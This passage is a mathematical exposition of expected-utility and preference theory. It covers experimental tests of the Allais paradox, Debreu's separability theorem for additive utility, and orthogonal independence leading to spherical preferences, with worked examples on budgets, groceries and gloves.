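A design in the "neither" column does not necessarily support independence. In one experiment by Michael Birnbaum with 197 participants, 29 per cent violated the axiom in Allais's direction and 24 per cent in the opposite direction. The difference was not significant, but more than half of the participants violated independence, about as many as if they had chosen by tossing coins.

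In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) call the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It appears most often with large hypothetical prizes, with a middle prize close to the top one, and when experimenters present each lottery as a plain list of probabilities. Blavatskyy and colleagues tabulate results from a Dutch study by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, in which 49 per cent of a representative population sample violated independence when the prizes were hypothetical millions, but only 26 per cent did when they were small and real. Among students in a laboratory, 8 per cent did so for small real prizes. Nobody has run the experiment with real millions, so it is hard to separate the effect of large prizes from the effect of hypothetical ones.

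The way lotteries are presented affects how often people violate independence. John Conlisk gave 236 people the usual Allais questions, and 50 per cent violated independence, mostly in the standard direction. When he presented the same lotteries to 212 others as a sequence of stages, only 28 per cent violated it, and the reverse pattern was more common. This fits Segal's suspicion that people do not treat a lottery in stages as equivalent to one in a single step. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the staged version is easier to think about and so produces fewer mistakes.

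The common-ratio effect also depends on how far the experimenter scales the probabilities down. Jonathan Leland and co-authors gave 137 people several versions of the question. In the standard display, 24 participants showed the standard pattern when the smaller probabilities were three quarters of the originals, and 87 did when they were a twentieth. In an alternative display of the same lotteries, which Blavatskyy and colleagues class as a frequency format, the numbers were 3 and 41.

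Random error could produce this dependence on scale even if everyone satisfied independence. Multiplying all the winning probabilities by a quarter also reduces the difference in expected utility between the options to a quarter, so an error of a given size is more likely to reverse the choice. Suppose everyone truly prefers the certain $3,000, but normally distributed errors lead 10 per cent to choose the gamble. If errors of the same size affect the scaled-down question, about 37 per cent will choose the 20 per cent chance of $4,000. About a third of the population will then show the common-ratio pattern and only 6 per cent its reverse.

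*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a test designed to avoid distortion from such errors. People give two valuations instead of making two choices. They state how large the safer prize must be to be exactly as good as the riskier one, before and after the probabilities are scaled. Independence requires the two amounts to be equal, and errors in both directions should roughly cancel out across many people. An online experiment with 900 participants found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference.

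This has not settled the matter. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that valuation tests are themselves biased, and that they lack predictive power under standard expected utility assumptions. The working paper *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences* accepts that noise might explain the older evidence. But its new experiment, which separates each person's preferences from noise without assuming a particular form of noise, finds individuals with genuine preferences of both kinds.

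The error argument is also weaker for the Allais choices than for the common-ratio effect. The vector from A to B is the same as the vector from C to D, so under expected utility the two options differ in expected utility by the same amount in both questions. Errors can produce an imbalance between the two patterns of violation only if they are larger in one question than in the other. In one experiment by Aurélien Baillon and co-authors with small real prizes, 56 per cent of 155 people showed the reverse of the Allais pattern and 3 per cent the standard one. Results like this count against independence and equally against theories in which indifference curves always fan out.

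More recent work supports the same conclusion. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of preference over a wide range of probabilities and prizes. They found regular patterns that no leading alternative to expected utility can explain. Most of those theories treat the two effects as features of a person's preferences everywhere in the triangle, but the direction of the violations evidently varies with the lotteries.

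Dong and Mononen offer a theory in which people dislike complexity. A lottery's value is its expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on its probabilities. In a simple version, the penalty depends on the number of possible prizes. Suppose utility is the prize in thousands of dollars, and the penalty is zero for a certain prize and 0.5 for a lottery with two possible prizes, counting $0 as a prize. The certain $3,000 then has value 3, and the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 has value 3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7. When both probabilities are divided by four, both options carry the penalty and their values are 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the ranking reverses. In this version, independence still holds among lotteries with the same set of possible prizes.

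### One mixing weight is enough

Segal proved that a continuous and monotone preference must satisfy the full independence axiom, for every α, if it satisfies a condition that looks weaker. Monotone means that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones always improves a lottery. The condition is that whenever p ~ q, there is for each r at least one α strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1−α)r ~ αq + (1−α)r. This α can be different for every choice of p, q and r. A person who makes the Allais choices must therefore violate even this condition if her preference is continuous and monotone.

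The proof first shows that indifference curves are straight. If we set r = q, the condition implies that between any two indifferent lotteries there is another that is equally good. Suppose p and q are indifferent, but some mixture of them is strictly better than both. On each side of that mixture, towards p and towards q, there is a nearest lottery that is indifferent to p and q. The condition requires another equally good lottery between these two, but there is none.

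Segal shows that the curves are parallel by applying the condition repeatedly. This gives pairs of indifferent mixtures, one of p with r and one of q with r, that come as close to r as we like. The line through each pair is parallel to the line through p and q. Suppose that a mixture of p with r were also indifferent to a mixture of q with r that puts a different weight on r. Repeating the procedure from this pair would give indifference lines with another slope, also as close to r as we like. Near r, lines with the two slopes would cross inside the triangle, which would make lotteries of different value indifferent to each other.

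No experiment can refute the weaker condition, because however many values of α are tried, another might work. No experiment can refute continuity either. Yet together with monotonicity they imply expected utility, which a single pair of Allais choices contradicts. Segal concludes that such experiments show only that a combination of attractive rules can lead to unattractive decisions, not which axiom is at fault. Without continuity, the implication fails. In one of his examples, a person ranks lotteries by their average payoff and, when averages are equal, puts last those whose chance of paying nothing lies between one third and two thirds. Her preference satisfies the weaker condition and monotonicity but violates independence.

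The theorem implies that if someone stands by the Allais choices and her preference is continuous and monotone, there must be lotteries p, q and r such that she finds p and q equally good but is not indifferent between their mixtures with r at any weight strictly between 0 and 1. By continuity, her preference between the two mixtures cannot change direction without passing through indifference, so she must favour the same one at every such weight.

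## Separability across coordinates gives additive utility

Most shoppers violate full additivity, because how much they want another loaf depends on how many they already have. Separability is a weaker condition that allows for this. If two options x and y agree on a set A of coordinates, their ranking must not depend on the values they share there. That is, if x′ and y′ are x and y with their values on A replaced by any others, the same for both, then x ≽ y if and only if x′ ≽ y′. This is full additivity restricted to vectors z that are zero wherever x and y differ.

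The voter who wants to stay close to the present budget satisfies separability. She prefers (1, 2, 0) to (2, 2, 0) because their squared lengths are 5 and 8. If both proposals also raised spending on roads by three billion, both squared lengths would rise by 9 and her ranking would not change. But if both instead spent two billion less on schools, they would become (−1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0), with squared lengths 5 and 4, and her ranking would reverse. Separability permits this reversal because the two proposals differ on schools.

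*Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) credits the condition to the economists Wassily Leontief and Gérard Debreu, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey. In *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, Wakker (1988) lists preferential independence, additivity, strong separability and the sure-thing principle among the condition's many names.

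### Debreu's theorem

A coordinate is essential if a change in it alone can make some option better or worse. The main theorem on separability comes from *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1983), which first appeared in 1960. A continuous preference on Rⁿ with at least three essential coordinates is separable if and only if there are continuous functions u₁, …, uₙ such that x ≽ y exactly when

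u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ) ≥ u₁(y₁) + … + uₙ(yₙ).

Additive utility implies separability, because the terms for shared coordinates cancel. The sums of u₁, …, uₙ and v₁, …, vₙ represent the same preference if and only if vᵢ = auᵢ + bᵢ for every i, where a is positive and the same for all coordinates. Doubling u₁ alone would change how much of the first good makes up for a loss of another.

The theorem also holds when each coordinate ranges over an interval, such as the positive numbers. Suppose a shopper ranks positive amounts of bread, milk and eggs by the product x₁x₂x₃. She is indifferent between (1, 2, 3) and (6, 1, 1), since both products are 6. The logarithm of the product, log x₁ + log x₂ + log x₃, ranks the bundles in the same order, so her preference is additive. Her preference would not be separable if amounts could be zero. Without bread, she would be indifferent between (0, 5, 1) and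 (0, 1, 1), but with one loaf she prefers (1, 5, 1) to (1, 1, 1).

### How to build the scale

We can recover the logarithms from the shopper's choices without knowing the formula. We start from (1, 1, 1), give each good a utility of zero there, and count the step from one loaf to two as one unit. She is indifferent between (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), so a second pint of milk and a second egg are also worth one unit each. She is also indifferent between (4, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1), so going from two loaves to four is worth as much as the second pint, which is one more unit. Continuing in this way gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 loaves utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

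We find half units by splitting a step between two goods. She is indifferent between (2, 1, 1) and (√2, √2, 1), and finds √2 loaves as good as √2 pints when the other amounts are one, so √2 loaves have utility ½. Repeated halving gives smaller fractions of a unit, and continuity determines the remaining values. The resulting utility is the logarithm to base 2. By the uniqueness part of the theorem, starting from another bundle or choosing another unit can change only the constants and the common scale.

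Separability ensures that the marks on different goods are consistent with each other. Here 0, 1 and 2 denote the marks on each scale, not quantities. The construction gives (1, 0, 0) ~ (0, 1, 0) ~ (0, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 0) ~ (1, 1, 0) ~ (0, 2, 0). If utility is a sum, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) must also be equally good, because both contain three units. Separability implies this indifference in two steps.

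- Raising the shared second coordinate in (1, 0, 0) ~ (0, 0, 1) gives (1, 1, 0) ~ (0, 1, 1). Raising the shared first coordinate in (0, 1, 0) ~ (0, 0, 1) gives (1, 1, 0) ~ (1, 0, 1). Hence (2, 0, 0) ~ (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0) ~ (0, 1, 1).
- Raising the shared second coordinate in (2, 0, 0) ~ (1, 0, 1) gives (2, 1, 0) ~ (1, 1, 1). Raising the shared first coordinate in (0, 2, 0) ~ (0, 1, 1) gives (1, 2, 0) ~ (1, 1, 1). So (2, 1, 0) ~ (1, 2, 0).

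The scale gives differences in utility a meaning that they lack for preferences in general. The second loaf is worth as much to the shopper as the third and fourth together, because each change makes up for the same loss of milk. These comparisons do not determine her attitude to risk. Suppose she always has one pint and one egg. If she maximises the expected value of log x₁ + log x₂ + log x₃, she is indifferent between two loaves for certain and a coin toss between one loaf and four. If she maximises the expected value of x₁x₂x₃, she prefers the coin toss, although she ranks bundles in the same way. Root and Sadler (2026) likewise note in *A Theory of Network Games Part I* that the utility they derive from separability generally differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

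Without continuity, a separable preference may have no additive utility. In an example adapted from Wakker, a person cares only whether each of three bank accounts is in credit, empty or overdrawn. She scores these as 1, 0 and −1, counts the third account five times, and prefers a higher total. She also breaks one kind of tie: if the third account is in the same condition either way, she would rather have the first account in credit and the second empty than the reverse. Her preference is separable and all three accounts are essential, but it has no additive utility. She is indifferent between (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and between (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). If utility were a sum, each indifference would be an equation, and adding the two and cancelling the common terms would give (1, 0, 0) ~ (0, 1, 0). But she strictly prefers (1, 0, 0). These few choices refute additive utility, although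 no finite set of her choices could refute completeness, transitivity, separability or continuity taken one at a time.

### Why two coordinates are not enough

With two coordinates, separability is a very weak condition. If more of each good is always better, then when two bundles have the same amount of one good, the bundle with more of the other is better, whatever that shared amount is. Every strictly increasing utility function of two coordinates is therefore separable.

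One of these is x₁ + x₂ + min(x₁, x₂). It can represent the value of x₁ left gloves and x₂ right gloves, both in hundreds, when each glove is worth 1 and each matching pair is worth an extra 1. The table gives the utility of nine bundles.

| | 0 left | 1 left | 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 right | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 right | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose this preference had an additive utility. The two bundles with utility 3 are equally good, and so are the three with utility 5. These ties would make every step from one column or row of the table to the next worth the same amount. The bundle (1, 5) is one step up from the middle and (3, 3) is one step to the right, so they would have to be equally good, but their utilities are 7 and 9.

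The hexagon condition rules out such cases. It requires that if (a, e) ~ (b, d) and (a, f) ~ (b, e) ~ (c, d), then (b, f) ~ (c, e). Root and Sadler state the theorem that a continuous preference with exactly two essential coordinates has an additive utility if and only if it satisfies separability and the hexagon condition. With three essential coordinates, the hexagon condition follows from separability, as in the derivation of (2, 1, 0) ~ (1, 2, 0) above.

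To draw the hexagon, we put left gloves on the horizontal axis and right gloves on the vertical one, and trace a path around the middle bundle, (1, 3). The path starts directly below the middle bundle, at (1, 1), and follows the indifference curve to (0, 3), directly to the left of the middle bundle. It then goes up to (0, 5), which is on the middle bundle's indifference curve, and across to (1, 5), directly above the middle bundle. From there it follows the indifference curve until it is level with the middle bundle, drops to the middle bundle's indifference curve, and goes left until it is directly below the middle bundle. With additive utility, the path ends where it started and forms a hexagon with two sides that are pieces of indifference curves. For the gloves, the path goes through (2, 3) and (2, 1.5) and ends at (1, 1.5) instead of (1, 1), so the hexagon does not close.

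Vertical lines, horizontal lines and indifference curves are three families of curves in the plane. If utility is additive, plotting u₁(x₁) against u₂(x₂) turns all three into families of parallel straight lines. Debreu based his proof on a geometric theorem about when such a transformation is possible. Gerhard Thomsen proved the theorem for smooth curves, and Wilhelm Blaschke in general.

The Thomsen condition can replace the hexagon condition. It states that if (a, t) ~ (b, s) and (b, u) ~ (c, t), then (a, u) ~ (c, s). Ted Bergstrom uses it in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* to show that x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂² has no additive form. The bundles (1, 1) and (3, 0) both have utility 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both have utility 17. The condition then requires (1, 2) and (8, 0) to be equally good, but their utilities are 7 and 8. The similar-looking function 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ does represent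 an additive preference, because it equals (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂), whose logarithm is log(1 + x₁) + log(1 + x₂).

A preference can satisfy separability over two goods but violate it when a third is added. Suppose the owner of the gloves also values money, and each hundred dollars adds 1 to her utility. If she has no right gloves, she prefers $150 to a hundred left gloves. If she has a hundred right gloves, the left gloves would complete a hundred pairs and add 2, so she prefers them to the $150. The number of right gloves is the same in both options, yet it changes her ranking, so her preference over all three goods violates separability.

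### The sure-thing principle

When the vectors are acts, separability across states is Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a person's ranking of two acts depends only on what they pay in the states where they differ. If two acts both pay $10 when the sun shines, changing that payment to $50 in both should not affect the ranking. The Allais choices violate the principle if each numbered ticket counts as a state. *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) states Debreu's theorem with the sure-thing principle as its separability condition.

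For three essential states, the theorem gives a utility of the form u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃), where the functions can have different shapes. Suppose a person ranks non-negative payoffs in rain, cloud and sun by √x₁ + x₂ + x₃. In rain, a rise from $0 to $1 and a rise from $1 to $4 are equally valuable, because each makes up for losing $1 in sun. In cloud, the first rise makes up for losing $1 in sun and the second for losing $3. She satisfies the sure-thing principle, but she does not maximise p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + p₃U(x₃) for any probabilities and any single function U. Additive utilities are unique up to a common scale and added constants, so U would have to be a multiple of both √x and x, apart from constants, which is impossible.

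Wakker (1984), in *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility*, supplies the missing condition. It is closely related to the tradeoff consistency that Wakker and Zank used later. Under this condition, if one rise in money outweighs some disadvantage in other states and a second rise does not outweigh it, then the second rise cannot be worth as much as the first in any other essential state. The square-root example violates this kind of consistency because its two rises are equal in rain but not in cloud.

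The condition forces the functions for the different states to order changes in money the same way. By continuity, each uᵢ is then a non-negative multiple of one function U, plus a constant. Dividing the multipliers by their sum gives the probabilities. The condition also implies separability and, with two states, the Thomsen condition, so the result holds for two states too.

The probabilities are unique only if we assume that U is the same in every state. One person might think rain has probability ¼ and value money equally in all weather, while another thinks rain is more likely but cares less about money when it rains. If their products of probability and utility differ by the same factor in every state, they will have the same preferences between acts, so we cannot infer each person's probabilities from those preferences alone.

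### Complements and the choice of coordinates

Bergstrom tests separability on bundles of cars, bicycles and gallons of petrol, listed in that order. A commuter who needs ten gallons to drive to work for a week would rather drive than cycle, so she prefers (1, 0, 10) to (0, 1, 10). Separability then requires her to prefer (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), that is, a car with no petrol to a bicycle. She could rationally prefer the bicycle, so separability is not a plausible requirement for these goods.

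Additive utility still allows some interaction between goods. With utility x₁x₂x₃, an extra loaf adds more when there is more milk, but with log x₁ + log x₂ + log x₃, which represents the same preference, it adds the same amount however much milk there is. Separability forbids a third good from affecting how a person trades two others against each other. With smooth additive utility, the rate at which they will exchange good j for good k is the ratio of the slopes uⱼ′(xⱼ) and uₖ′(xₖ), which does not depend on any other good. The commuter violates this because petrol changes how many bicycles a car is worth to her.

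A defender of the axiom can blame its failures on the choice of coordinates. One remedy is to group goods that interact. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) gives a version of Debreu's theorem in which each term of the sum can depend on a group of goods. Cars, bicycles and petrol could form a transport group, alongside food and housing. The theorem requires that the preference be separable across every combination of groups and that at least three groups matter. If only the transport group is separable from the rest, Bergstrom shows that utility has the form U(f(transport), other goods), where U increases with f. The commuter can then decide how to spend a given transport budget without considering her other purchases, but her utility need not be a sum.

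Root and Sadler allow one coordinate to interact with each of the others. They study games in which a player's own action s₀ may change how much she cares about each opponent's action, and give conditions under which her utility has the form g₁(s₀, s₁) + … + gₙ(s₀, sₙ). A student might gain more from a friend's studying if she studies too, but that gain must not depend on what her other friends do. Similarly, if s₀ were petrol, the value of a car could depend on the amount of petrol but not on the amounts of bicycles or food.

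Another remedy is to describe the goods more finely. Barten and Bohm (1982), in *Consumer Theory*, define a commodity by its physical characteristics, location and date, and by the state of the world when there is uncertainty. A finer description does not by itself remove complements, since a car on Monday still needs petrol on Monday. It can also create new dependencies between goods, because a large lunch reduces the value of dinner. *Myopic Separability* notes that the economists Irving Fisher, John Hicks and Robert Lucas were averse to requiring additively separable preferences.

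One could instead use coordinates closer to what the commuter wants, such as journeys by car and journeys by bicycle. These may well be separable from her other interests, but the theorem also assumes that any value of one coordinate can occur with any values of the others. That assumption may fail here because the number of journeys to work in a week is limited. Redescribing the options can therefore preserve separability but remove some of the bundles needed to build the scale.

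Whether a preference is separable depends on the choice of axes. A voter who wants to minimise x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ has separable preferences over schools, hospitals and roads. Her preference is no longer separable if we replace the first two coordinates with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which measure total spending on schools and hospitals and the difference between them. The difference affects how she trades the total against roads. The voter who cares only about distance has separable preferences in every set of perpendicular axes. Chambers and Echenique apply Debreu's theorem to such rotated axes.

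## Orthogonal independence and the three kinds of preference it allows

Separability covers only shared changes in coordinates where the two options agree. Orthogonal independence also covers some changes in coordinates where they differ. Chambers and Echenique state the axiom for a person who starts from a vector w and chooses between two changes, x and y. If z is orthogonal to both x and y, then

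w + x ≽ w + y if and only if w + x + z ≽ w + y + z.

The axiom applies from every starting point w, which might be the status quo for a voter or a shopper's existing possessions.

The voter who likes the present budget satisfies the axiom. Let x = (1, 2, 2), y = (4, 0, 0) and z = (0, 1, −1), as before. Starting from the present budget, she prefers x. Now suppose the government has already committed an extra three billion to hospitals, so that w = (0, 3, 0). Then w + x = (1, 5, 2) and w + y = (4, 3, 0) have squared lengths 30 and 25, so she prefers y. Adding z, which moves a billion from roads to hospitals, gives (1, 6, 1) and (4, 4, −1), with squared lengths 38 and 33. She still prefers y because z adds 8 to both squared lengths.

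### A simpler form of the axiom

Orthogonal independence is equivalent to a shorter condition: if d is orthogonal to x − y, then x ≽ y if and only if x + d ≽ y + d. The axiom implies this condition because, starting from x, the options x and y are changes of zero and y − x. Since d is orthogonal to both changes, adding it to both options does not affect their ranking. Conversely, if z is orthogonal to both x and y, it is orthogonal to x − y, which is the difference between w + x and w + y, so the shorter condition implies the original axiom.

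The vector d need not be orthogonal to x or y. For the two budget proposals, x − y = (−3, 2, 2). The vector d = (2, 3, 0) is orthogonal to this difference, although its inner product with each proposal is 8. Adding d to the proposals gives (3, 5, 2) and (6, 3, 0), with squared lengths 38 and 45. These differ by 7, as did the original squared lengths, 9 and 16.

In three dimensions, orthogonal independence covers the shifts in a plane perpendicular to the line through the two options. Full additivity covers every shift, while separability covers none for these two proposals, because they differ on all three issues.

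We can also picture the axiom by sliding a plane at right angles to itself. The ranking of the options on the plane must not change as they move with it. *Revealed Invariant Preference* describes separability similarly, as invariance under transformations that apply to only part of the space. In three dimensions, separability concerns planes on which one coordinate is constant, while orthogonal independence also concerns planes tilted at any angle. Orthogonal independence is therefore the same as separability in every set of perpendicular axes. For any x and y, we can choose axes with one parallel to x − y, so that the two options differ only along that axis.

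### The three kinds of preference

With three or more coordinates, a continuous preference satisfies orthogonal independence if and only if it is of one of these kinds:

- It is linear, so there is a vector u such that x ≽ y exactly when u·x ≥ u·y.
- It has an ideal point x*, and x ≽ y exactly when x is at least as close to x* as y is.
- It has a worst point x*, and x ≽ y exactly when x is at least as far from x* as y is.

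Chambers and Echenique, who proved this theorem, call all three kinds spherical, counting a plane as the limit of ever larger spheres.

Political scientists call preferences with an ideal point Euclidean, but they often use the word in a weaker sense. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) calls a group's rankings Euclidean if one can assign a point to every voter and every alternative so that voters prefer closer alternatives. An analyst may choose those points to fit the rankings, whereas in Chambers and Echenique's theorem the options already have coordinates and only the ideal point has to be found.

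Preferences with a worst point describe people who want something unpleasant kept far from their homes. Öztürk, Peters and Storcken (2013), in *Strategy-proof location of a public bad on a disc*, use such preferences to study where to put garbage dumps and nuclear plants. Each person reports her worst point, and a rule selects a site within a disc. They prove that the rule must always follow the wishes of one particular person if nobody can ever gain by misreporting and the rule never selects a site when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. Without a boundary such as the edge of the disc, people with these preferences would have no favourite site, because a more distant one would always be better.

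### One formula for all three

Every spherical preference has a utility function of the form

u(x) = c‖x‖² + v·x,

where c is a number and v is a vector. If c is zero, the utility is linear. Otherwise, we can complete the square:

c‖x‖² + v·x = c‖x + v/(2c)‖² − ‖v‖²/(4c).

The last term is a constant, so utility depends only on the distance from x to the centre, x* = −v/(2c). The centre is an ideal point if c is negative and a worst point if c is positive. For example, the utility −‖x‖² + 2x₁ + 4x₂ has c = −1 and v = (2, 4, 0), so it describes a voter whose ideal is a rise of one billion for schools and two billion for hospitals.

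If v stays fixed and c approaches zero, the centre moves further away and the spheres flatten. Let v = (1, 0, 0) and c = −1/(2R), so that the ideal point is (R, 0, 0). The indifference surface through zero is then a sphere of radius R, which touches the plane x₁ = 0 at zero. One unit from zero along the plane, the gap between sphere and plane is about 0.05 if R is 10 and 0.0005 if R is 1,000. A voter who wants an enormous increase in school spending will therefore rank modest proposals almost exactly as if her utility were x₁.

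To check that these preferences satisfy the axiom, we expand the squared lengths after a shift d:

‖x + d‖² − ‖y + d‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖y‖² + 2d·(x − y).

If d is orthogonal to x − y, the last term is zero. The linear part of the utility difference is also unchanged, because v·(x + d) − v·(y + d) = v·(x − y). Adding d to both options therefore changes neither the difference in their utility nor their ranking.

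For any other shift, the difference in utility changes by 2c d·(x − y). This explains why the voter in the earlier example switched to preferring y to x after a cut of two billion to schools. With the utility −‖x‖², x was originally better than y by 7. The inner product of d = (−2, 0, 0) with x − y = (−3, 2, 2) is 6, so the shift reduced the difference by 12 and left x worse than y by 5.

### Preferences that violate the axiom

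Separable preferences can violate orthogonal independence. Suppose a voter has the utility −(x₁² + 4x₂² + x₃²), so that being a billion away from her ideal on hospitals is as bad as being two billion away on schools. Her preference is separable because her utility is a sum with one term per issue. She is indifferent between (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which both have utility −4. Their difference is (2, −1, 0), and d = (1, 2, 0) is orthogonal to it. Adding d to both gives (3, 2, 0), with utility −25, and (1, 3, 0), with utility −37, so she strictly prefers (3, 2, 0).

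Her indifference surfaces are ellipsoids, stretched along the schools and roads axes. They would be spheres if we measured hospital spending in half-billions, so whether she satisfies the axiom depends on the units.

City-block distance, the sum of the distances along each axis, also gives separable preferences that violate the axiom. A voter with the utility −(|x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃|) is indifferent between the budgets (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), because each is a total of two billion from her ideal. Cutting a billion from schools and a billion from hospitals in each budget shifts both orthogonally to their difference and gives (0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0). She prefers the first, which is her ideal, to the second, which is still two billion away.

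Humphreys and Laver (2009), in *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria*, pointed out that any choice of distance is a psychological assumption about how people weigh differences on one issue against differences on another. Euclidean distance assumes that voters combine differences across issues by Pythagoras' theorem. Humphreys and Laver thought the few studies of voters tended to favour city-block distance, but considered the question open.

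A preference can have circular indifference curves and still violate the axiom. Glazer and Grofman (1988), in *Limitations of the spatial model*, describe a voter who wants a new school half a mile from her house, because a school next door would be noisy and one far away would be inconvenient. The best sites form a ring around the house. If only distance matters, her indifference curves consist of circles centred on the house, but moving the school farther away makes her better off up to half a mile and worse off beyond that.

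Suppose the house is at (0, 0) on a map in miles. She prefers a school half a mile east, at (0.5, 0), to one at the house itself. Moving both schools a mile north, at right angles to the line between them, puts them at (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). They are now about 1.12 miles and one mile from the house, so she prefers the second. The axiom excludes such preferences by requiring utility to keep rising, or keep falling, with distance from the centre.

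### Adding monotonicity or convexity

A monotone spherical preference must be linear. The other two kinds violate monotonicity, because raising every coordinate from an ideal point makes a person worse off, and lowering every coordinate from a worst point makes them better off.

A much weaker condition is enough to rule out a centre. Suppose some nonzero change z never makes the person worse off, wherever she starts. She cannot have an ideal point, because adding z there would make her worse off. She cannot have a worst point x* either, because adding z to x* − z would take her to it. For example, if a trader's preferences satisfy the axiom and an extra dollar never makes her worse off, her preferences must be linear in all goods. Chambers and Echenique note that it is even enough to assume that no option is strictly better, or strictly worse, than all the others near it.

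Strict convexity leaves only preferences with an ideal point. For any spherical utility, the midpoint of x and y satisfies

u(½x + ½y) = ½u(x) + ½u(y) − (c/4)‖x − y‖².

If c is negative, the midpoint of two different options has more than their average utility, so it is strictly better than the worse of them, as strict convexity requires. If c is zero, the midpoint of two indifferent options is as good as they are. If c is positive, the midpoint of two indifferent options is worse than both. For example, a resident who is indifferent between a waste dump a mile east of her house and one a mile west would not accept one halfway between them, at her house.

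### The sphere of preferences

Chambers and Echenique show that the set of spherical preferences, excluding indifference among all options, is itself a sphere. A spherical preference on Rⁿ is determined by n + 1 numbers, c and the n entries of v. Multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change the ranking, so we can scale them to make c² + ‖v‖² equal to 1. The vector (c, v) is then a point on the unit sphere in n + 1 dimensions, and each point on that sphere gives a different preference. Total indifference is excluded because its c and v are both zero, so they cannot be scaled to length 1.

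This is easiest to picture for utilities of the same form with two coordinates, which correspond to points on a globe, with c as the height above the plane of the equator. The southern hemisphere contains the preferences with an ideal point, which is at zero for the south pole, where c = −1. The northern hemisphere contains the preferences with a worst point, which is at zero for the north pole. The equator contains the linear preferences, one for each direction in the plane. Directly opposite points on the globe represent reversed preferences.

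As a preference moves from the south pole towards the equator, its ideal point goes to infinity. Just south of the equator, with c = −0.01 and v almost exactly (1, 0), the ideal point is about (50, 0). Just north of it, with c = 0.01 and the same v, the preference has a worst point at about (−50, 0). These two preferences rank options near zero almost identically, since both mostly favour a larger first coordinate.

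Chambers and Echenique use the topology of closed convergence to define how close preferences are. Suppose a sequence of preferences converges this way, and the k-th preference ranks xₖ at least as high as yₖ. If xₖ approaches x and yₖ approaches y, the limiting preference must rank x at least as high as y. *Recovering utility* (2023) motivates this definition with the idea that people with similar preferences should make similar choices.

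The sphere is compact, meaning that any sequence of preferences on it has a subsequence that converges to a preference on it. The set of preferences with ideal points is not compact on its own. If the ideal point moves through (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0) and so on, the preferences converge to the linear one with utility x₁, which has no ideal point. Compactness helps an analyst recover a preference from finitely many choices.

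### When the axiom is plausible

If z changes only goods or issues that neither x nor y affects, the case for the axiom is the same as the case for separability. But z can also be orthogonal to x when both change the same goods, because the terms of their inner product can cancel. Suppose the trade x = (1, 1, 0) gives a shopper a loaf of bread and a pint of milk, and z = (1, −1, 0) gives her a loaf in exchange for a pint. After z, she has more bread and less milk, so the loaf in x is worth less to her and the pint is worth more. These effects cancel only if an extra loaf lowers the value of bread as much as an extra pint lowers the value of milk.

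Under spherical utility, the marginal utility of good i, the rate at which utility rises with xᵢ, is 2cxᵢ + vᵢ, so it changes at the same constant rate, 2c, for every good. There is little reason to expect equal rates for bread and milk, especially since each rate depends on the unit in which the good is measured, and that unit is arbitrary.

The shopper who ranks positive amounts of bread, milk and eggs by their product violates the axiom. She is indifferent between (1, 4, 1) and (2, 2, 1), since both products are 4. Adding (2, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to their difference, gives (3, 5, 1) and (4, 3, 1), with products 15 and 12, so she now prefers the first. The two extra loaves are worth more to her with the first bundle, which has less bread and more milk. Her preference is separable and monotone, and her reaction seems reasonable.

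If a consumer never minds having more of any good, the axiom allows only linear utility over net trades. Linear utility suits perfect substitutes, such as two brands of petrol that a driver will always exchange at the same rate, but not most shopping, because it implies that the tenth loaf is worth as much as the first. The axiom allows the value of each extra loaf to fall if the preference has an ideal point, but then some quantity of bread must be too much, even if the shopper can give the excess away.

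Policy positions fit the axiom better. A voter can think that spending is too high as easily as too low, so an ideal point is a natural assumption. If all the issues are budgets in billions, it also makes some sense to compare equal deviations on different issues. This comparison is much harder to interpret when one issue is the tax rate and another is the number of immigrants.

Every objection to separability also applies to orthogonal independence. Stoetzer and Zittlau (2015), in *Multidimensional Spatial Voting with Non-separable Preferences*, consider separability too restrictive for mass elections because it implies that voters do not care how a party's platform combines positions on different issues. Milyo (2000), in *Logical Deficiencies in Spatial Models*, argues that separable policy preferences conflict with the usual assumptions about how individuals maximise utility.

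Taxes can create such a conflict. Suppose a voter prefers two billion more for schools to one billion more for roads. If both budgets also included ten billion more for hospitals, her taxes might be so high that she would choose the cheaper roads proposal. The hospital spending is the same in both budgets and orthogonal to the other changes, so this reversal violates both separability and orthogonal independence.

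Glazer and Grofman show that limits on what an economy can produce may give a voter two separate favourite policies. In their example, workers can either build highways or grow apples. The first few additional highways reduce the apple harvest, but once the network is large enough to reach the growers, further highways make apple growing more productive. A voter who values both goods may like a small network and a large one equally, and prefer either to one of medium size. Along any straight line in policy space, c‖x‖² + v·x is a quadratic function with at most one peak, so her preference cannot be spherical.

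## Why orthogonal independence forces spheres

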